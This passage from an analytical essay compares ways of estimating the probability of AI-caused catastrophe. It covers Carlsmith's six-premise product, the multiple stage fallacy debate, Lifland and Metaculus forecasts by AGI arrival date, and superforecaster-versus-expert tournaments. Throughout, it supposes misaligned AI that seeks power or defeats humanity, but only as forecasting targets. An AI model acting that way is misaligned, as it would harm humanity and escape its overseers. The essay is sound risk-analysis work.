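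The 2070 horizon also makes the estimate hard to update. Someone who now expects such systems by 2030 might raise the 65% to 95%, which brings the product to 7.5%. But Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise partly reflects his point that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If most of that time is gone, the 40% should probably rise too, and at 60% the product would be 11%.

Carlsmith revised his total but gave no new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070, the product would have risen only to about 8%, so he had probably changed his mind about other premises too. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a project that makes such comparisons easier. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions,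 to review the argument, and published each person's probabilities.

### Objections to multiplying stages

Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing this method the "multiple stage fallacy". *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* describes its three parts. When people estimate the probability of each stage, they don't adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that a catastrophe could happen by another route. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

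The essay replies to a philosophy blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, whose p(doom) from misalignment is 2.6%. The blogger gives a 90% chance that people eventually build superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training then aligns them, and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods do. If both fail, the blogger gives a 60% chance that people see a near miss and shut the AI down and, if they don't, a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity.

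These stages fit the full calculation quite well. The chance that alignment fails is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the risk of catastrophe if it does is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Multiplying these two figures by the 90% gives 2.6%. The estimate is therefore low mainly because the blogger is optimistic about alignment, and the risk if alignment fails is still high.

The blogger replies that each probability already assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must go wrong. This defence is fair, but people can easily underestimate how much one failure should change the next probability. Suppose half of all possible worlds are easy, with a 95% chance that any given approach works, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Before anyone tries, each approach has a 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training fails, the world is probably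 a hard one, and the chance that better methods work falls to 49%. Both approaches therefore fail 15% of the time instead of 9%, which raises p(doom) from 2.6% to 4.4%.

Multiplying stages can also make catastrophe look too likely. The essay describes someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels modest. Over the century, that implies a 63% chance of extinction. Equally cautious numbers can produce a low or a high estimate of catastrophe, depending on whether the forecaster lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival.

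Lifland raised a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thought Carlsmith's argument treated the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If people survived until 2070 with powerful misaligned systems still around, they would have avoided catastrophe so far but would not have reached that state.

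Carlsmith anticipated several of these problems. He called his total a lower bound, since catastrophes can happen even if one of the premises is false, and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%, but admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to the six-premise version. His best reply is that using fewer premises is also risky, because a single broad question can hide how many separate things have to happen.

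### Risk by arrival date

Another approach is to estimate the risk separately for each arrival date. Lifland asked for such forecasts in September 2022 in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), and Kokotajlo soon reported that the thread had become a Metaculus question. The table compares Lifland's answers with Metaculus's figures from November 2025.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's probability in 2022 | Lifland's risk | Metaculus risk |
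|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030s | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 15% |
| Overall, using Lifland's timeline | | 50% | 22% |

The Metaculus figures are very probably the community's forecasts. They appeared next to the controls for entering a prediction, but default settings wouldn't normally differ from one period to the next. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* also treats earlier answers to the question, which ranged from 50% down to 9.3%, as forecasts. The two 50% figures are less certain to be forecasts, because 50% is also an obvious starting point for a slider.

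The bottom row uses the same timeline for both sets of risks, so the whole gap between 50% and 22% comes from different views of how dangerous AGI would be at each date. Lifland's risk falls slowly because he thought some worlds would be safe with ordinary precautions no matter when AGI arrived, and he wasn't sure that extra years would make governments and companies cooperate better. The Metaculus risk falls by more than two thirds between the late 2020s and the 2060s.

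As a result, news about timelines should affect the two estimates differently. Suppose someone now gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, 40% in the 2030s, 15% in 2040–2059 and 5% later. The total rises only about five points, to 56%, with Lifland's risks, but 12 points, to 34%, with the Metaculus risks.

### How much of the disagreement comes from timelines

Kokotajlo once named timelines as his main crux in an exchange with a commenter whose p(doom) was at most 10%. The commenter thought civilization could well survive with little progress on alignment, much as in Karnofsky's "minimal-dignity" future. Kokotajlo gave that route about a 10% chance and thought the commenter gave it about 80%. He expected things to happen too quickly for people to carry out even the basic measures Karnofsky described.

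In Kokotajlo's estimate, timelines affect both the chance that AGI arrives by a given date and the risk once it does. But he also complained that AI companies weren't taking even basic precautions, because they didn't think the problem was serious and were under pressure to compete. A later arrival date wouldn't automatically change either the companies' views or the pressure to compete, so timelines probably explain only part of his disagreement with the commenter.

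The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence because many people answered the same questions. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

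A survey after the tournament asked about extinction assuming that advanced AI had arrived by 2070. The arrival forecasts below come from Hadshar's companion report on timelines.

| Survey question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100 if there is AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100 if there is transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

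AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. Transformative AI means AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in a year.

Multiplying the first two rows gives a risk of 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts, about nine times as much. The experts were 1.5 times as confident that AGI would arrive and thought it six times as dangerous if it did. On a logarithmic scale, timelines explain about a fifth of the gap. In percentage points, they explain either 7% or 39% of it, again depending on which factor is changed first.

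In the last two rows, the products are 0.038% and 0.45%, so the experts' estimate is about twelve times as high. The difference in timelines contributes a factor of almost four and the difference in danger a factor of three, so timelines explain more than half of the gap. The same people in the same survey seem to disagree mainly about danger when the milestone is AGI, but mainly about timelines when it is rapid economic growth.

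These calculations are rough because only 23 AI experts answered the survey and multiplying medians doesn't give a true median. The experts who answered both sets of questions had put the overall risk at 2%, more than the 1.2% from the first two rows. Some of the difference could come from AGI that arrives after 2070.

The timelines are also badly out of date, as Metaculus forecasters now expect "general AI" around 2030. Because the survey separated arrival from danger, a superforecaster who now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain can replace the 13% with nearly 100% and get a risk of about 1%. That figure may also need revising, because someone answering in 2022 may well have imagined AGI arriving in the 2050s or 2060s, after decades of preparation.

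A follow-up project in 2023 tested the role of timelines more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. By the end, the median sceptic put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Yet they gave almost the same chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% and 88%, respectively).

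Despite that agreement, different timelines could still explain part of the gap, since one group could have expected powerful AI in 2035 and the other in 2090. But if risk depended on the arrival date as the Metaculus figures suggest, that difference would explain only a factor of about three, while the two estimates differ by a factor of about 170.

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. AI displacing humans is already close to the outcome they were forecasting, so it would be misleading to call this a disagreement about timelines in the usual sense. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period, and the concerned group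 gave 40%.

The two groups would also change their minds for different reasons. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were often about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power. This makes sense if the sceptics doubt that misaligned AI could kill everyone or that society would let it, because even a large change in S would then hardly affect their p(doom).

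### When one number is enough

A single p(doom) is useful for comparing AI with other dangers, provided the horizon and outcome are the same. In the tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.1%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A government dividing its budget between the two needs totals like these, though it also needs to know how much the money would help. Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the size of the risk, but both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers between different dangers.

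Separate estimates aren't always more reliable than an overall judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked when machines would outperform humans at every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two events should be close together. A p(doom) built from such a survey could change greatly depending on which question the forecaster used for the arrival date.

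Overall forecasts have problems too. *Is it so much to ask* lists Metaculus forecasts that are hard to reconcile, including a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 and an implied 12% chance that the population falls by more than 95%. Forecasters also have little reason to be accurate about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a reward for predicting it.

It makes sense to estimate p(doom) both directly and by multiplying separate probabilities, then compare the results. If someone's separate probabilities multiply to 2% but their overall judgment is 20%, they have either left out a route to catastrophe or misjudged at least one of the numbers.

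### What an estimate should state

The first things to check in a p(doom) estimate are the outcome it covers and its time horizon. In the same autumn, Metaculus forecasts gave a 2% chance of extinction within five years after AGI and a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in 2025–2029. The questions define AGI differently, but much of the gap probably arises because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive and can take longer than five years.

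An estimate should also define the dangerous capabilities and give the chance that they arrive by each of several dates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. The tournament's definition is closer to AI that can replace most human labor, and AI could meet Field's definition years before it can do that.

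The amount of safety effort matters just as much, as Greenblatt's range from 7% to 75% shows. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports a survey with separate questions on the risk from too little technical safety research and the risk from misalignment as a whole. A respondent could give a lower answer to the first question because they expected significant risk to remain even after a huge research effort.

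Finally, an estimate should separate the chance that alignment is unsolved from the risk of catastrophe if it is. For the worked example, a forecaster could write:

If researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of useful work a year, I put the chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss within 12 years at 34%. Dangerous capabilities have a one-in-three chance of arriving in year 4 and the same chance of arriving in year 10. Alignment will certainly be unsolved in year 4 and has a two-in-three chance of still being unsolved in year 10. Once dangerous capabilities arrive, the risk is 60% if alignment is unsolved and 9% if it is solved.

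A reader who agrees with all of this but would replace the 60% with 30% gets a p(doom) of about 18%.
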